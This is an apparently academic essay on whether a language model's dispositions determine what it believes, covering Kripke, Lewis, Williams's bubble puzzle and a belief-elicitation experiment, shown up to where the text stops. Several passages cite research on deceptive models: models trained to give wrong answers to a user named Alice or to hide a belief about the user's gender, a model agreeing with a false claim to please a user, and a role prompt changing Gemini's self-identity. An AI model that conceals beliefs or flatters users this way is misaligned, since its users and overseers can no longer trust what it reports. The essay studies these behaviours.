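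The dispositionalist's best-known defence is that every disposition depends on other things being equal. We call salt soluble even though it does not dissolve in water already saturated with salt, and we don't list everything that could prevent it from dissolving. It would be unfair to expect a complete list for belief, but Boghossian's objection does not depend on the length of the list. A chemist can explain how saturation prevents salt from dissolving in terms of particles and temperature, without assuming that salt is soluble. A story request, a code name and a false news report, however, seem to have in common only that their meanings make "Lyon" an appropriate reply.

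Dispositionalists also appeal to idealisation in science. Kripke doubted that anyone could know how he would add enormous numbers if his brain were stuffed with extra matter. Boghossian borrows Jerry Fodor's answer that we know the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure, without knowing everything else that would be true if such gases existed. Similarly, we might know that a person with enough time and memory would add enormous numbers correctly.

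Boghossian accepts this answer but warns that only some idealisations are legitimate. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that does not give it the ability to overtake hares. He admits that nobody has a systematic account of which idealisations are legitimate, and he thinks it is up to Kripke to show that the dispositionalist's idealisations are illegitimate.

Giving a language model a longer context window seems a fair idealisation. It is harder to judge whether restoring the lost carry is fair too. If the network has a general procedure for carrying that something disrupts in the thirteenth column, then ignoring the disruption is like ignoring friction. If the network never learned to carry there, restoring the carry is more like making the tortoise faster. The two networks could have the same *f*, so a dispositionalist who relied on this difference would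 have to look inside them.

She could also deny that she needs conditions in which error is impossible. Schwitzgebel requires only that a believer match enough of a stereotype, which allows for a few wrong answers. This avoids Boghossian's demand for a guarantee of truth. But Schwitzgebel's stereotypes already depend on the content of the belief, so they do not help to ground that content.

### Four kinds of false output

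When a model outputs something false, a dispositionalist can say that it has a false belief, that it has a true belief that something is masking, or that it has no belief on the subject. Smith and colleagues face similar choices when they look for clear examples of deception. They take an interpretationist view of belief, and they think one can often find out what a model believes by asking it, provided its answers stay consistent when the questions are rephrased, though this may fail if the model is keeping up a lie.

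Suppose a user asks when a minor French architect was born, and the model gives the wrong year, 1841. If it would give the same year however the question was worded, and would infer from it that he was 29 in 1870, it seems to have a false belief. If it gives 1836 on a second attempt and 1852 on a third, it probably has no belief about the exact year. It may still believe he was born in the nineteenth century, since all three answers imply this. A masked true belief is plausible only if, in some other context, the model would give the right year or admit that it does not know.

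If a user insists that the capital of France is Lyon and the model agrees, it may have acquired a false belief by taking the user's word for it. Or it may still believe that the capital is Paris, but an aim to please the user masks that belief. We could test this by asking it to plan a train journey to the French capital. A route to Paris would suggest masking, while a route to Lyon would suggest that its belief had changed.

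This test is weaker for a language model than for a person. The best evidence that people are lying is that they act against what they say, but Smith and colleagues note that acting and speaking are not clearly distinct for a model that only converses. The route is more text, and the model might also have written it to please the user. With animals, we can usually assume that they want food or safety and work out what they believe from what they do. Smith and colleagues are much less sure which goals to attribute to a language model, if any. When we know neither its goals nor its beliefs, its behaviour is poor evidence of either. Smith and colleagues suggest that models which take actions, such as coding agents, may provide better evidence.

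**An instruction to play a character.** Suppose a user asks the model to play a geography teacher who gets everything wrong, and it outputs "Lyon". We might compare the model to an actor, who does not believe her lines. In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung show that researchers mean several things when they describe a model as playing a role. They classify these views by their interpretation of the model's behaviour, their assumptions about its internal processes and whether they apply to everything the model does. Three of the views involve role play, and they include a fourth, the "parrot view", for contrast. The four views lead to different conclusions about the geography teacher.

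| View | What it claims | Verdict on "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot | The model repeats patterns from its training text and has no mental states. | Nobody believes anything. |
| Simulator | All of the model's behaviour simulates characters. We can describe the characters as having beliefs, but not the model. | The teacher believes that Lyon is the capital. The model believes nothing. |
| Persona selection | The model internally represents the beliefs of the characters it simulates. It may or may not have beliefs of its own. | The teacher believes that Lyon is the capital. The model's own beliefs, if any, are a further question. |
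| Situational role play | The model plays roles in some situations and acts on its own beliefs in others. | The model may believe that Paris is the capital, with the role masking the belief. |

Role play can mask a belief only if the model has beliefs of its own. The masking diagnosis therefore fits the situational view and some versions of persona selection, but not the simulator view, on which the model only simulates characters and has no beliefs of its own.

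Smith and colleagues' experiments give the diagnosis some support. In one test from an existing dataset, the model plays a secret agent who is guarding documents under the White House and has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied as if it were writing fiction, describing its own rigid posture and expressionless face. After prompts from this dataset, Gemini almost always identified itself as Gemini again when told that it could stop role playing. It was much harder to get Gemini to drop a false identity when its instructions began "You are Qwen" (another model), but not when they began "Pretend you are Qwen".

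Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt "You are Qwen" probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, and was not an instruction to lie. If so, the prompt gave Gemini a false belief, whereas "Pretend you are Qwen" may only have masked a true one. Telling a model to stop role playing would then be like removing the padding from a glass to see whether it breaks. But we rely on what the words mean to identify which prompts mask a belief and which instructions remove the mask.

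Berger and Dung discuss David Chalmers's suggestion that a model which never drops a character has that character's beliefs and is not merely playing a role. They consider it an open question how persistently the model must stay in character. The better a model plays a role, the more it behaves like someone who has the relevant beliefs, so its outputs may not be enough to show whether it has those beliefs or is only playing the role.

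Millière and Buckner report that language models have failed on trivial variations of familiar puzzles, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Suppose someone asks a model to compare one kilogram of metal with two kilograms of feathers, and it answers that they weigh the same. It might falsely believe this, or have no stable belief about weights. But it may also have responded as if the question were the usual one, in which case its answer expresses the true belief that a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers weigh the same.

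Millière and Buckner warn against treating a system's performance as a direct measure of its competence. A model can give right answers by relying on superficial patterns, and it can give wrong ones because something unrelated to the ability interferes, which is close to masking. But when a model's answer changes with the wording of a question, we have to know that the two wordings mean the same thing before we can decide whether the new wording interfered with the answer or exposed a lack of belief.

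### Conditions that mention no content

All these diagnoses relied on what the prompts mean. A dispositionalist could try to avoid this by choosing a condition she can state in terms of strings and probabilities alone.

She might count only the model's most probable answer. This would exclude accidents of sampling, such as a "Lyon" sampled once in a thousand attempts. But if a model outputs "Lyon" 40 per cent of the time, "Paris" 30 per cent and "It's Paris" 30 per cent, its most probable answer is "Lyon", although it names Paris more often. Grouping the answers by meaning, as Farquhar and colleagues do, would fix this but would again rely on the answers' content. "Lyon" may also be by far the most probable answer when the user has asked for a story about a French government in Lyon.

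Using the majority answer over many prompts would make one odd story matter less. We could not include every prompt, because most strings of tokens are nonsense. If we included only prompts that ask for the capital of France, we would be selecting them by content. A dispositionalist could instead weight each prompt by how often people send it, which requires no judgement about meaning. But then a model that became popular with novelists could lose its belief about Paris even though its weights and *f* stayed the same.

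Majorities can also be wrong. Boghossian makes this point against the view that using a word correctly means using it as one's community does. If one person can mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night, so can 17,000 people just like her. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in answer to nearly every prompt. Defining content by the majority of responses would then give us "horse or cow" again.

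Dretske's proposal about learning suggests another condition, that the prompt should resemble the model's training text. We could measure the resemblance without mentioning content, for instance by the probability the model assigns to the prompt. But training text contains novels, jokes and mistakes as well as encyclopaedias. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice. They think such a model may know that the answers are false, or may have come to believe that the right answer changes when Alice asks. A question from Alice closely resembles this model's training text, so its wrong answers would count as given in normal conditions. We could exclude the false and fictional training text, but only by judging its content. We could instead appeal to what training selected the model's states to do, but that would be a different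 theory, since it relies on the model's history as well as its dispositions.

A dispositionalist might instead appeal to the empty context, and say that a model believes whatever it outputs when nobody has given it a story, a character or an opinion to agree with. But a literally empty context contains no question for the model to answer. If we add only a question, we have to choose it by its meaning, and we get the wrong result for anything the model learns during a conversation. Suppose a user mentions that her name is Ana, and the model uses the name correctly from then on. It seems to believe that she is called Ana, but it would not give this name if someone asked for the user's name with no earlier conversation. We could keep the parts of the context that inform the model and remove those that ask it to pretend. But the wording of the two may differ very little, as with "You are Qwen"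 and "Pretend you are Qwen", and we tell them apart by what they mean.

Removing the context would not remove what a model learned in training. Smith and colleagues describe models trained to act on a belief about the user's gender without revealing it. Such a model might conceal the belief even if the question were the only text in its context window.

A dispositionalist could combine the four conditions by taking the model's most probable answer to each of many common questions about a subject, asked on their own, and seeing which answer is most common. For the capital of France, this would almost certainly give "Paris". This would be a sensible way to find out what a model believes about many simple subjects, but she would still have to choose the questions and group the answers by meaning.

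Her most promising option is to use Lewis's method instead of looking for a single list of normal conditions. The theory would include clauses about pretending, joking and taking someone's word, as well as about beliefs and aims, and its Ramsey sentence would replace the names of all these states with variables. A request for a story would then count as abnormal because it tends to cause a state that changes how beliefs affect outputs. The theory would define Boghossian's background beliefs together with the other states, so nobody would have to identify them first. It would still have to borrow the meanings of inputs and outputs from English, or do without them. It would also explain the content of the model's beliefs only if the whole pattern of inputs, states and outputs fitted one assignment of contents better than any other.

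## Whether dispositions settle on one content

Even if a dispositionalist overcomes all these difficulties and her theory no longer relies on what anything means, the model's dispositions may still fit several incompatible assignments of content equally well. In that case, they underdetermine what the model believes.

### Mary and the cello

In *Inquiry*, Stalnaker discusses Mary, who plays the cello at 3 a.m. The natural explanation is that she wants to annoy her neighbour Fred and believes that playing the cello will annoy him. According to Schwarz's *Mental content and functional role*, Stalnaker draws two conclusions from the case. The first is that Mary's behavioural dispositions do not settle whom her attitudes are about, because her twin on Twin Earth has the same dispositions but wants to annoy Twin Fred. The second, much stronger conclusion is that her dispositions entail nothing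 about the content of her attitudes, because the contents of belief and desire cancel out.

The idea seems to be that Mary plays the cello because she wants to annoy Fred and believes that playing will annoy him. We could replace annoying Fred with another result in both the desire and the belief. Mary would also play if she wanted to make it rain and believed that playing the cello at night makes it rain.

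Schwarz replies that Stalnaker gives no real argument for the stronger claim, and that it seems plainly false. We should compare all of Mary's dispositions with a complete hypothesis about what she believes and wants, and most such hypotheses will not fit. For instance, her cello playing would make no sense if she had Schwarz's beliefs and desires. If she played because she wanted rain, we would expect her to stop once it was raining and to carry on after Fred had moved out. Someone could add that she thinks playing brings rain only when Fred is at home and the sky is dry, but then we would expect her to invite Fred over during a drought.

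Schwarz is right that an agent's total dispositions rule out many candidate contents for its beliefs, but they may not rule out enough to leave only one. He reports that Lewis and J. Robert G. Williams both found a troubling amount of underdetermination when they assumed only that agents are disposed to satisfy their desires in light of their beliefs.

Schwarz's reply to Stalnaker is part of an argument against a popular view, which he finds in Fodor, Dretske and Barry Loewer, that a state's functional role determines only its attitude type, while something else, such as its causal connections with the environment, determines its content. Schwarz asks us to imagine a state with the role of a desire for coffee: it causes whatever behaviour the subject believes will get her coffee. But its causal connections give it the content that horses can fly. The state doesn't play the role of a desire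 that horses can fly, and it has the wrong content to be a desire for coffee. Schwarz concludes that no such state is possible, and the only explanation he can think of is that functional role constrains content.

A defender of the division could say that mismatched states are rare because learning keeps a state's role aligned with its causal connections, whereas Schwarz claims that such states are impossible. His argument is convincing, but it rules out only contents that would require a different role. The model trained on exchanged city names has a state with one role and two plausible contents, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either.

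### Three explanations of "Paris"

If a person gave the kinds of replies that language models give, we would assume that she wanted to be cooperative and believed what she said. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks which beliefs and desires, if any, motivate a model's replies. At least three combinations would explain why a model answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France:

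- The truth-telling hypothesis is that the model believes that Paris is the capital and aims to say what is true.
- The falsehood hypothesis is that it believes that Lyon is the capital and aims to say what is false.
- The text-matching hypothesis is that it believes that texts usually continue with "Paris" and aims to output what texts usually contain.

The falsehood hypothesis doesn't by itself explain why the model always answers "Paris", since a model that only wanted to say something false could also answer "Marseille" or "Nice". Perhaps it aims to state the particular falsehood that its users accept. But the same model will also output "Lyon is not the capital" and "Either Paris or Lyon is the capital". If it believes that both of these are false, it believes that Lyon is the capital and that neither Paris nor Lyon is, which is a contradiction. We could remove the contradiction by supposing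 that the model makes an exception for sentences containing "or", or that it uses "or" to mean *and*. Either change makes the hypothesis fit the outputs again, but leaves it far more complicated than its competitor.

The text-matching hypothesis is harder to dismiss. To separate it from the truth-telling hypothesis, we need a prompt for which the answer found in most texts is false. Suppose most texts on the subject contain the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. Asked whether it is, a model that knows the truth and aims to tell it will answer "No", and a model that aims to match most texts will answer "Yes".

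If the model answers "No", a supporter of text-matching can say that it aims to match well-informed texts, such as encyclopaedias. If it answers "Yes", a supporter of truth-telling can say that it shares the popular misconception. Asking the model what most people think about the Great Wall and whether they are right would not help us decide between the two hypotheses. Both predict that the model will correct the misconception, because texts containing that question in those words usually do so.

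Anthropic's *The persona selection model* treats the assistant that users talk to as a character the model simulates. The text-matching hypothesis could therefore attribute a less contrived aim to the model, which is to output what this character would write. If the character is honest and well informed, this version of the hypothesis predicts every reply that the truth-telling hypothesis predicts.

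A model seems to need information about France to work out what a well-informed character would write about it. The two hypotheses are still rivals, though, because a state can carry information without being a belief. They differ over whether the model has beliefs about France or only about what the character would write.

### Why changing the aim works so often

We can restore the fit in a more systematic way by using standard decision theory. Let P(w) be the model's degree of belief that the world is way w, and let U(r, w) be how much it values giving reply r if the world is that way. The expected value of the reply is then

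EV(r) = Σ P(w) × U(r, w),

where the sum runs over the ways the world might be. Suppose that the model gives whichever reply has the highest expected value, and that it considers only two possibilities, that Paris is the capital and that Lyon is.

On the first hypothesis, the model is 99 per cent confident in Paris, and it values a correct reply at 1 and an incorrect one at 0. The expected value is 0.99 for "Paris" and 0.01 for "Lyon". On the second hypothesis, the model is 99 per cent confident in Lyon, but it values a correct reply at 99 if Paris is the capital and at only 1/99 if Lyon is. The expected value is 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 for "Paris" and 0.99 × 1/99 = 0.01 for "Lyon". Both hypotheses therefore predict "Paris" by the same margin.

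New evidence does not distinguish the two hypotheses either. Suppose the model reads a report that is a thousand times more likely if Lyon is the capital than if Paris is. On both hypotheses, "Lyon" then has about ten times the expected value of "Paris", so the model changes its answer. Choices depend only on the products of P and U, so if we multiply the degree of belief in some possibility by a number and divide all the values under that possibility by the same number, every choice stays the same, whatever evidence arrives. Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility.

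Stalnaker's remark about cancelling is true in this precise sense, but he overstated it. The products themselves are not arbitrary, and a hypothesis that gets them wrong predicts the wrong replies. Total dispositions can therefore rule out most combinations of belief and desire without distinguishing a model that is nearly certain of Paris from one that is nearly certain of Lyon.

An experimenter might try to hold the model's desires fixed by telling it what to value. Smolin and Wilder study how far models comply with instructed payoffs. If a model complied perfectly, they could infer its beliefs from its choices. But both hypothetical models above would appear to comply with an instruction to earn one point for every correct answer. To conclude that a model values the point equally whichever city is the capital, we have to assume something about its beliefs or about which desires are reasonable.

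### Solving for Karl

The general problem is radical interpretation, which Donald Davidson named in 1973. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the version that Lewis published a year later. Lewis's task is to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from physical facts alone: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest."

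Chalmers points out that Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only facts about behaviour. For a language model, Davidson's interpreter would have the function *f* from strings to probabilities, while Lewis's could also examine the weights and activations. So only Davidson's version tests a purely dispositional theory.

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, explains how this becomes a theory of what belief is. Everyone can agree that Karl has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the correct interpretation of him includes them. Interpretationists add that Karl has them *because* the correct interpretation includes them. They then have to say what makes an interpretation correct without mentioning what Karl believes. One proposal is that the correct interpretation is the one on which his dispositions to choose are rational, given his evidence.

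Mathematical results called representation theorems give some reason to think that dispositions settle on one content. Roughly, they show that if an agent is rational and we know her preferences among enough options, we can calculate her degrees of belief and how much she values each outcome. But the theorems require preferences among a very wide range of options. Williams objects that real agents never face most of these choices, since nobody can decide, for example, whether a fly on Alpha Centauri keels over.

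### The bubble puzzle

Williams develops an argument that Lewis sketched in 1984. Karl sees some banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of reach. He hits the near end to send the notes up where he can catch them. The obvious interpretation is that Karl wants to be rich in a normal world and believes both that he lives in one and that hitting the seesaw will make him rich.

On the rival interpretation, Karl believes things behave normally only inside a bubble a few hundred miles across. He wants to be rich in a world like that and believes hitting the seesaw there will make him rich. He gives almost no credence to being in a normal world, so he has no reason to consider what he would want there. Both interpretations explain why he hits the seesaw.

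The puzzle extends to everything Karl might do. Williams sorts the possible worlds into cells. Two worlds share a cell if no evidence Karl could directly receive and no action he could directly take distinguishes them. A normal world and its bubble counterpart share a cell because they differ only outside the bubble. Williams proves that two interpretations predict the same choices on any evidence if they agree about the probability and value of each cell as a whole, even if they distribute that probability and value among the worlds inside the cell in completely different ways.

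The proof assumes evidential decision theory, on which the value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is given that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory, which Lewis himself accepted, instead weights each hypothesis about the causal background by how likely the agent thinks it is, regardless of which act she performs. Williams illustrates the difference with a politician who may announce progressive taxation. Outside her bubble there may be either a uniform world like ours or hellfire. Williams prints 0.48 for the credences in the uniform world, but the table uses 0.49 so that the credences add up to 1 and agree with his totals.

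| World | Original credence and value | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Hellfire outside, she announces | 0.01, −100 | 0.49, 10 |
| Hellfire outside, she does not | 0.01, −100 | 0.01, −100 |
| Uniform world, she announces | 0.49, 10 | 0.01, −100 |
| Uniform world, she does not | 0.49, 0 | 0.49, 0 |

The swap exchanges the two worlds in which she announces, which belong to the same cell. On evidential decision theory, announcing is worth (0.01 × −100 + 0.49 × 10) / 0.5 = 7.8 before the swap and the same afterwards. On causal decision theory, it is worth 0.02 × −100 + 0.98 × 10 = 7.8 before the swap but 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × −100 = −45 afterwards, because the swap makes her much more confident of hellfire and so changes the weights. Lewis's sketch therefore does not work on causal decision theory, the theory of rational choice he accepted.

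Williams repairs the argument by swapping more between the two hypotheses. If we give the hellfire hypothesis everything that belonged to the uniform hypothesis, and vice versa, announcing is again worth 7.8 on causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist can therefore still interpret a sensible politician as almost certain that there is hellfire just outside her bubble.

The size of the bubble depends on what counts as immediate evidence and action. The bubble of a person on a mountaintop extends to the stars if she sees them directly, but hardly extends beyond her if she is directly aware only of colours and shapes. If we describe a text-only model without using meanings, its evidence and actions are strings, so its bubble contains only text. France is outside that bubble, so a world in which Paris is the capital of France and a world in which there is no France belong to the same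 cell if the same strings reach the model in both.

Some of Williams's alternative interpretations leave the agent's degrees of belief undefined for any difference finer than a cell. Under such an interpretation, a text-only model would have beliefs only about text, which is very close to the text-matching hypothesis. Williams associates the corresponding view about people with George Berkeley, who held that external objects are ideas. The bubble puzzle is harder to treat as a mere paradox when it concerns a model, because many people already think that language models have no beliefs about anything except text, whereas few would accept that humans have no beliefs about stars.

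It would not help the dispositionalist to argue that models lack the orderly degrees of belief and values that the proof assumes, because less orderly dispositions would give her fewer facts with which to rule out rival interpretations.

### Charity, reasonableness and natural properties

Williams allows that a little indeterminacy about what people believe is plausible, but he will not accept that there is no fact about whether anyone thinks about distant stars. Like Lewis, he concludes that a correct interpretation must do more than make choices rational. Philosophers have proposed several further constraints, and a dispositionalist who wants to ground content needs to know whether these constraints presuppose that the model's states already have content or only help to select a content for them.

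Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should prefer interpretations on which the subject is mostly right. This counts against the falsehood hypothesis, on which the model is wrong about nearly every capital city, and against the hypothesis that the model is nearly certain that Lyon is the capital of France. It counts less clearly against text-matching, since a model that believes texts usually continue with "Paris" is also right. We could prefer interpretations that give the model true beliefs about as many subjects as possible, which would favour beliefs about France, but this adds a requirement beyond truth.

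Whether the principle of charity presupposes content depends on how we state the principle. *Reply to Bernard Williams Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* objects to Davidson's claim that charity reduces the indeterminacy that W. V. Quine found in meaning, arguing that charity is a rule for translating into the interpreter's language. If it is indeterminate whether the interpreter's word "Tabitha" refers to a cat or to the cosmos minus the cat, translating someone else's words into the interpreter's language will not remove the indeterminacy. This is a strong objection to a version of charity that requires agreement with the interpreter. A version that requires the subject's beliefs to be *true* avoids the objection, because we then compare possible contents directly with the facts, without referring to anyone's language.

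Substantive rationality requires more than consistency. A person who believes that things stop being normal a few hundred miles away can have consistent beliefs, but her evidence gives her no good reason to believe this. Someone can also consistently value correct answers about capitals thousands of times more in one situation than in another, but it is hard to see what reason she could have. Williams makes this requirement central to *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), which Pautz's *Book Symposium* describes as a sketch of reductive definitions of representation in nonrepresentational terms. On this approach, the correct interpretation is the most reasonable one that fits the agent's evidence and choices.

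The constraint ranks possible contents by how reasonable it would be to believe or want them, without assuming that a state already has a particular content. But which beliefs are reasonable depends on the evidence, and in the 2016 paper, Williams describes Karl's evidence by its content, for example that Karl sees a cube three metres to his left. Williams acknowledges that his theory explains the content of belief and desire in terms of the content of perception and action, which he calls source intentionality. He leaves open whether something further explains source intentionality.

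This explanation is still informative for people, since Karl can see and throw cubes. A text-only model's only evidence and actions are strings. A model that has read "Paris is the capital of France" many times can reasonably believe that Paris is the capital, provided it understands the sentence. If we treat the sentence only as a string of characters, the evidence makes it reasonable to believe at most that certain strings follow others. So the constraint supports the truth-telling hypothesis only if the inputs already have content for the model.

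Substantive rationality also depends on which desires are reasonable. If a person seemed to care only about continuing texts in the usual way, we would look for another interpretation, because that would be a very strange desire. It is much less clear that the desire would be strange in a language model, given how it was trained.

Lewis's own solution was to prefer natural properties. Some properties, such as being an electron, mark real similarities between things, and others, such as being an electron or a Tuesday, are gerrymandered. Lewis held that natural properties are more eligible to be what people think about, and Williams explains that a property ranks higher the shorter its definition in terms of the properties that microphysics uses. This constraint selects among contents without assuming that the thinker's states have content. It also gives Lewis a reply to Kripke's sceptic, because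 addition seems more natural than quus.

Naturalness does little to settle the content of the belief about France. Being a capital city would take a long definition in microphysical terms, and Paris and Lyon seem to need equally long ones. The shape of a string may even have a shorter physical definition than being the seat of a government, in which case naturalness would favour text-matching. Williams also warns that the proposal is easiest to apply to words, and much harder to extend to thoughts unless they have a language-like structure.

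### Interpreting language models

Interpretationism is attractive to anyone who thinks models have beliefs, partly because it doesn't depend on what a model is built from. Lederman and Mahowald used it to explain how a model could invent a name for Robespierre. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a version they call objective interpretationism. Goldstein compares beliefs with tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of geology. Similarly, a model has beliefs and desires if and only if they belong to the best theory of its behaviour. On this view, a model's beliefs are real and do not require structured representations inside it.

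The comparison with tectonic plates is a reply to people who say that a useful theory of beliefs only describes the model *as if* it had them, since nobody thinks plates are only a manner of speaking. But it does not settle which theory is best when several fit the behaviour. Geologists would prefer a simpler theory, and simplicity is a good reason to reject the falsehood hypothesis, which treats "or" as a special case. It is a weaker reason to reject text-matching, which explains all of a model's replies by one aim and one kind of belief. A supporter of truth-telling can answer that the model would need a great many beliefs about texts to cover every wording of every question, whereas one belief about Paris explains its replies to all the wordings of a question about Paris. This may be the best argument for the ordinary interpretation, but it depends on treating the different wordings as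 questions about one subject.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent. They start from simple observations, such as that it understands us when we ask for the capital of France. They then rely on the premise that mental states come in networks, so a system that answers questions must also have beliefs, desires and intentions. They deny that this makes them functionalists, and they argue that ChatGPT aims at truth.

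This is a reasonable way to argue that models have minds, since we usually approach other people the same way. It cannot show what fixes the content, because the observation that ChatGPT understood a question about France already includes the content. Someone who favours text-matching would say that we have observed only a string and a reply. Cappelen and Dever also take seriously the possibility of alien minds whose contents differ from ours. If a language model could have such contents, all three hypotheses about "Paris" might be wrong, and an interpreter limited to human concepts would never find the correct one.

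In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the systems we talk to are at least quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes that p, whether or not it really believes anything. People can therefore discuss a model's quasi-beliefs without first settling whether it has a mind.

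Appealing to quasi-belief only postpones the question of content. If a model's behaviour can be interpreted both as truth-telling and as text-matching, then by the simple definition the model quasi-believes the contents that both interpretations assign. With suitable quasi-desires, it could even quasi-believe that Lyon is the capital of France. Chalmers needs some rule about which interpretations are appropriate, and that rule would have to select between contents, as charity, reasonableness or naturalness is meant to do.

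In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism ascribes too much. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying that it wants to find the dust in an apartment, but DeVita thinks this does not describe what is happening inside it. He worries that words such as "believe" and "know" suggest that a model has the same kinds of states as living things. He also thinks that talk of quasi-beliefs captures too little, because it describes behaviour in psychological terms and may miss whatever distinctive states the model does have.

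An interpretationist can accept that a vacuum cleaner has very simple beliefs, or reply that a description of its motor and sensors predicts its movements just as well and more simply. The second reply is harder to give for a language model, because nobody can predict its answers by hand from its weights. DeVita's worry about misleading words is fair, but it is about whether the model's states are beliefs, not which contents they have.

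His own proposal has the same difficulty about content. He replaces belief and knowledge with "cognitive graphs". In a K-state, which corresponds to knowledge, a query leads to relevant items in the information the model acquired in training, and those items lead to an output. A B-state, which corresponds to belief, adds an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. These descriptions avoid psychological words, but an item is relevant to a query because of what they are about. If a graph connects a query about the French capital with information about Paris, we still need to know what makes that information about Paris rather than about the string "Paris".

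### Whether there has to be an interpreter

Talk of interpretation suggests an interpreter, whose own thoughts have contents. If a model's belief is about Paris because a human would interpret it that way, the belief's content is derived from the content of human thoughts. As with meanings borrowed from English, this is not circular for models, but it can't explain content in general, because a human interpreter would need a second interpreter to give her thoughts their contents, and so on.

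Interpretationists usually deny that they need an actual interpreter. Williams asks the reader to work out Karl's beliefs from his evidence and choices, but adds that the real question is whether the facts about Karl's evidence, his choices and what is rational determine the facts about his beliefs. An interpretation here is just an assignment of contents, and one assignment can fit best even if nobody thinks of it, just as a set of points has a line of best fit even if nobody draws it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore think interpretationism and narrow dispositionalism differ mainly in emphasis, since on both views what matters is how the agent is disposed to act.

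So the interpreter can be just a way of speaking, in which case she does not make the theory circular. But the standards for a best fit must then do everything her judgement seemed to do. A line of best fit depends on a rule for measuring the distance between the line and the points, and two rules may give different lines. Fit with the model's dispositions does not by itself settle whether its beliefs are about France or about text. Truth, reasonableness and naturalness might settle this, but they are not dispositions of the model, and reasonableness can settle it only if the model's evidence already has content.

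Researchers rarely notice that they are choosing an interpretation. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that claims about a model's beliefs should rest on its behaviour because methods that look for beliefs inside the network are too fragile. A researcher who follows this advice will read the model's replies as English and conclude that it believes Paris is the capital of France. This is very likely the right interpretation to use, but the researcher has supplied the connection between the string "Paris" and the city.

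## Whether models have stable dispositions, and what has them

A dispositional theory attributes beliefs to a language model only if the model has the relevant dispositions. If its answers about a subject followed no pattern, there would be nothing for the truth-telling and text-matching hypotheses to explain, and the theory would imply that the model has no belief on that subject.

There is good evidence that leading models have stable dispositions on easy questions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) repeatedly asked models the same questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a change of answer. The leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models further trained on a narrow task often did, for example by taking incompatible positions on introspection. Researchers use such models to study misbehaviour, and this inconsistency may limit what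 they can learn from them.

Repeating a question tests only one of the dispositions that belong to a belief. Someone who believes that a patient is probably ill should also recommend a test and accept a bet on the diagnosis at favorable odds. Smolin and Wilder's experiment tests these other dispositions.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In the first of Smolin and Wilder's three domains, the model reads a short profile of a real person from an American health survey and considers whether that person has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and considers whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the materials for two versions of a social science experiment and predicts whether the first version will produce the higher average response.

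The model receives sixteen prompts for each case. It has to give a numerical probability in one, choose among five levels of likelihood in two, and decide between two options in the other thirteen. One of these thirteen contains only the question of what to do, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve add a rule for deciding, with three framings at four levels each. At any one level, an agent that maximises expected value would make the same decision under all three framings.

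Suppose that a model's degree of belief that a patient has the disease is 0.25. A consistent agent would then act when the level is 20 per cent, but not when it is 33.3 per cent:

| Framing | 20 per cent level | 33.3 per cent level |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability of disease reaches a threshold | 25% is above 20%, so screen | 25% is below 33.3%, so do not screen |
| Bet on the disease, losing 1 point if the patient is healthy | Gain 4 points if ill: 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25, so accept | Gain 2 points if ill: 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25, so decline |
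| Weigh a missed case against a needless screening, which costs 1 | A missed case costs 4: not screening costs 0.25 × 4 = 1 and screening costs 0.75, so screen | A missed case costs 2: not screening costs 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and screening costs 0.75, so do not screen |

An observer who saw these six decisions could infer that the degree of belief lies between 20 and 33.3 per cent, and could predict roughly what probability the model would state. Real models are less tidy, so Smolin and Wilder make the inference statistically. They write z for the hidden number that represents the degree of belief. For each of the thirteen decisions,

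logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z).

Here a = 1 is the option that is appropriate if the patient has the disease, and logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is one half and rises without limit as p approaches 1. The number β measures how sharply the decision depends on z. The model's actual threshold for that prompt is the value of z at which it is equally likely to choose either option, which occurs when logit(z) = −α/β.

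If a model follows an instructed threshold τ, then α = −β · logit(τ), and the right-hand side becomes β · (logit(z) − logit(τ)). With z = 0.25 and β = 5, the model screens the patient 81 per cent of the time at a threshold of 20 per cent, and 12 per cent of the time at 33.3 per cent. If β is 1, the figures are 57 and 40 per cent, so the same degree of belief has much less influence on the decision.

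The formula has to be this restrictive because a single real number has infinitely many digits, so it could encode any list of sixteen answers. If the answers could depend on z in any way, success at predicting them would be no evidence of belief. The formula, with β required to be positive, allows only that a = 1 becomes steadily more likely as z rises. In a post on the psychology of language models, Wilder justifies such restrictions more generally by noting that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre combination of beliefs and preferences. Smolin and Wilder also tried adding a second hidden number and allowing more flexible curves, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

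### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They estimated α and β on one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements.

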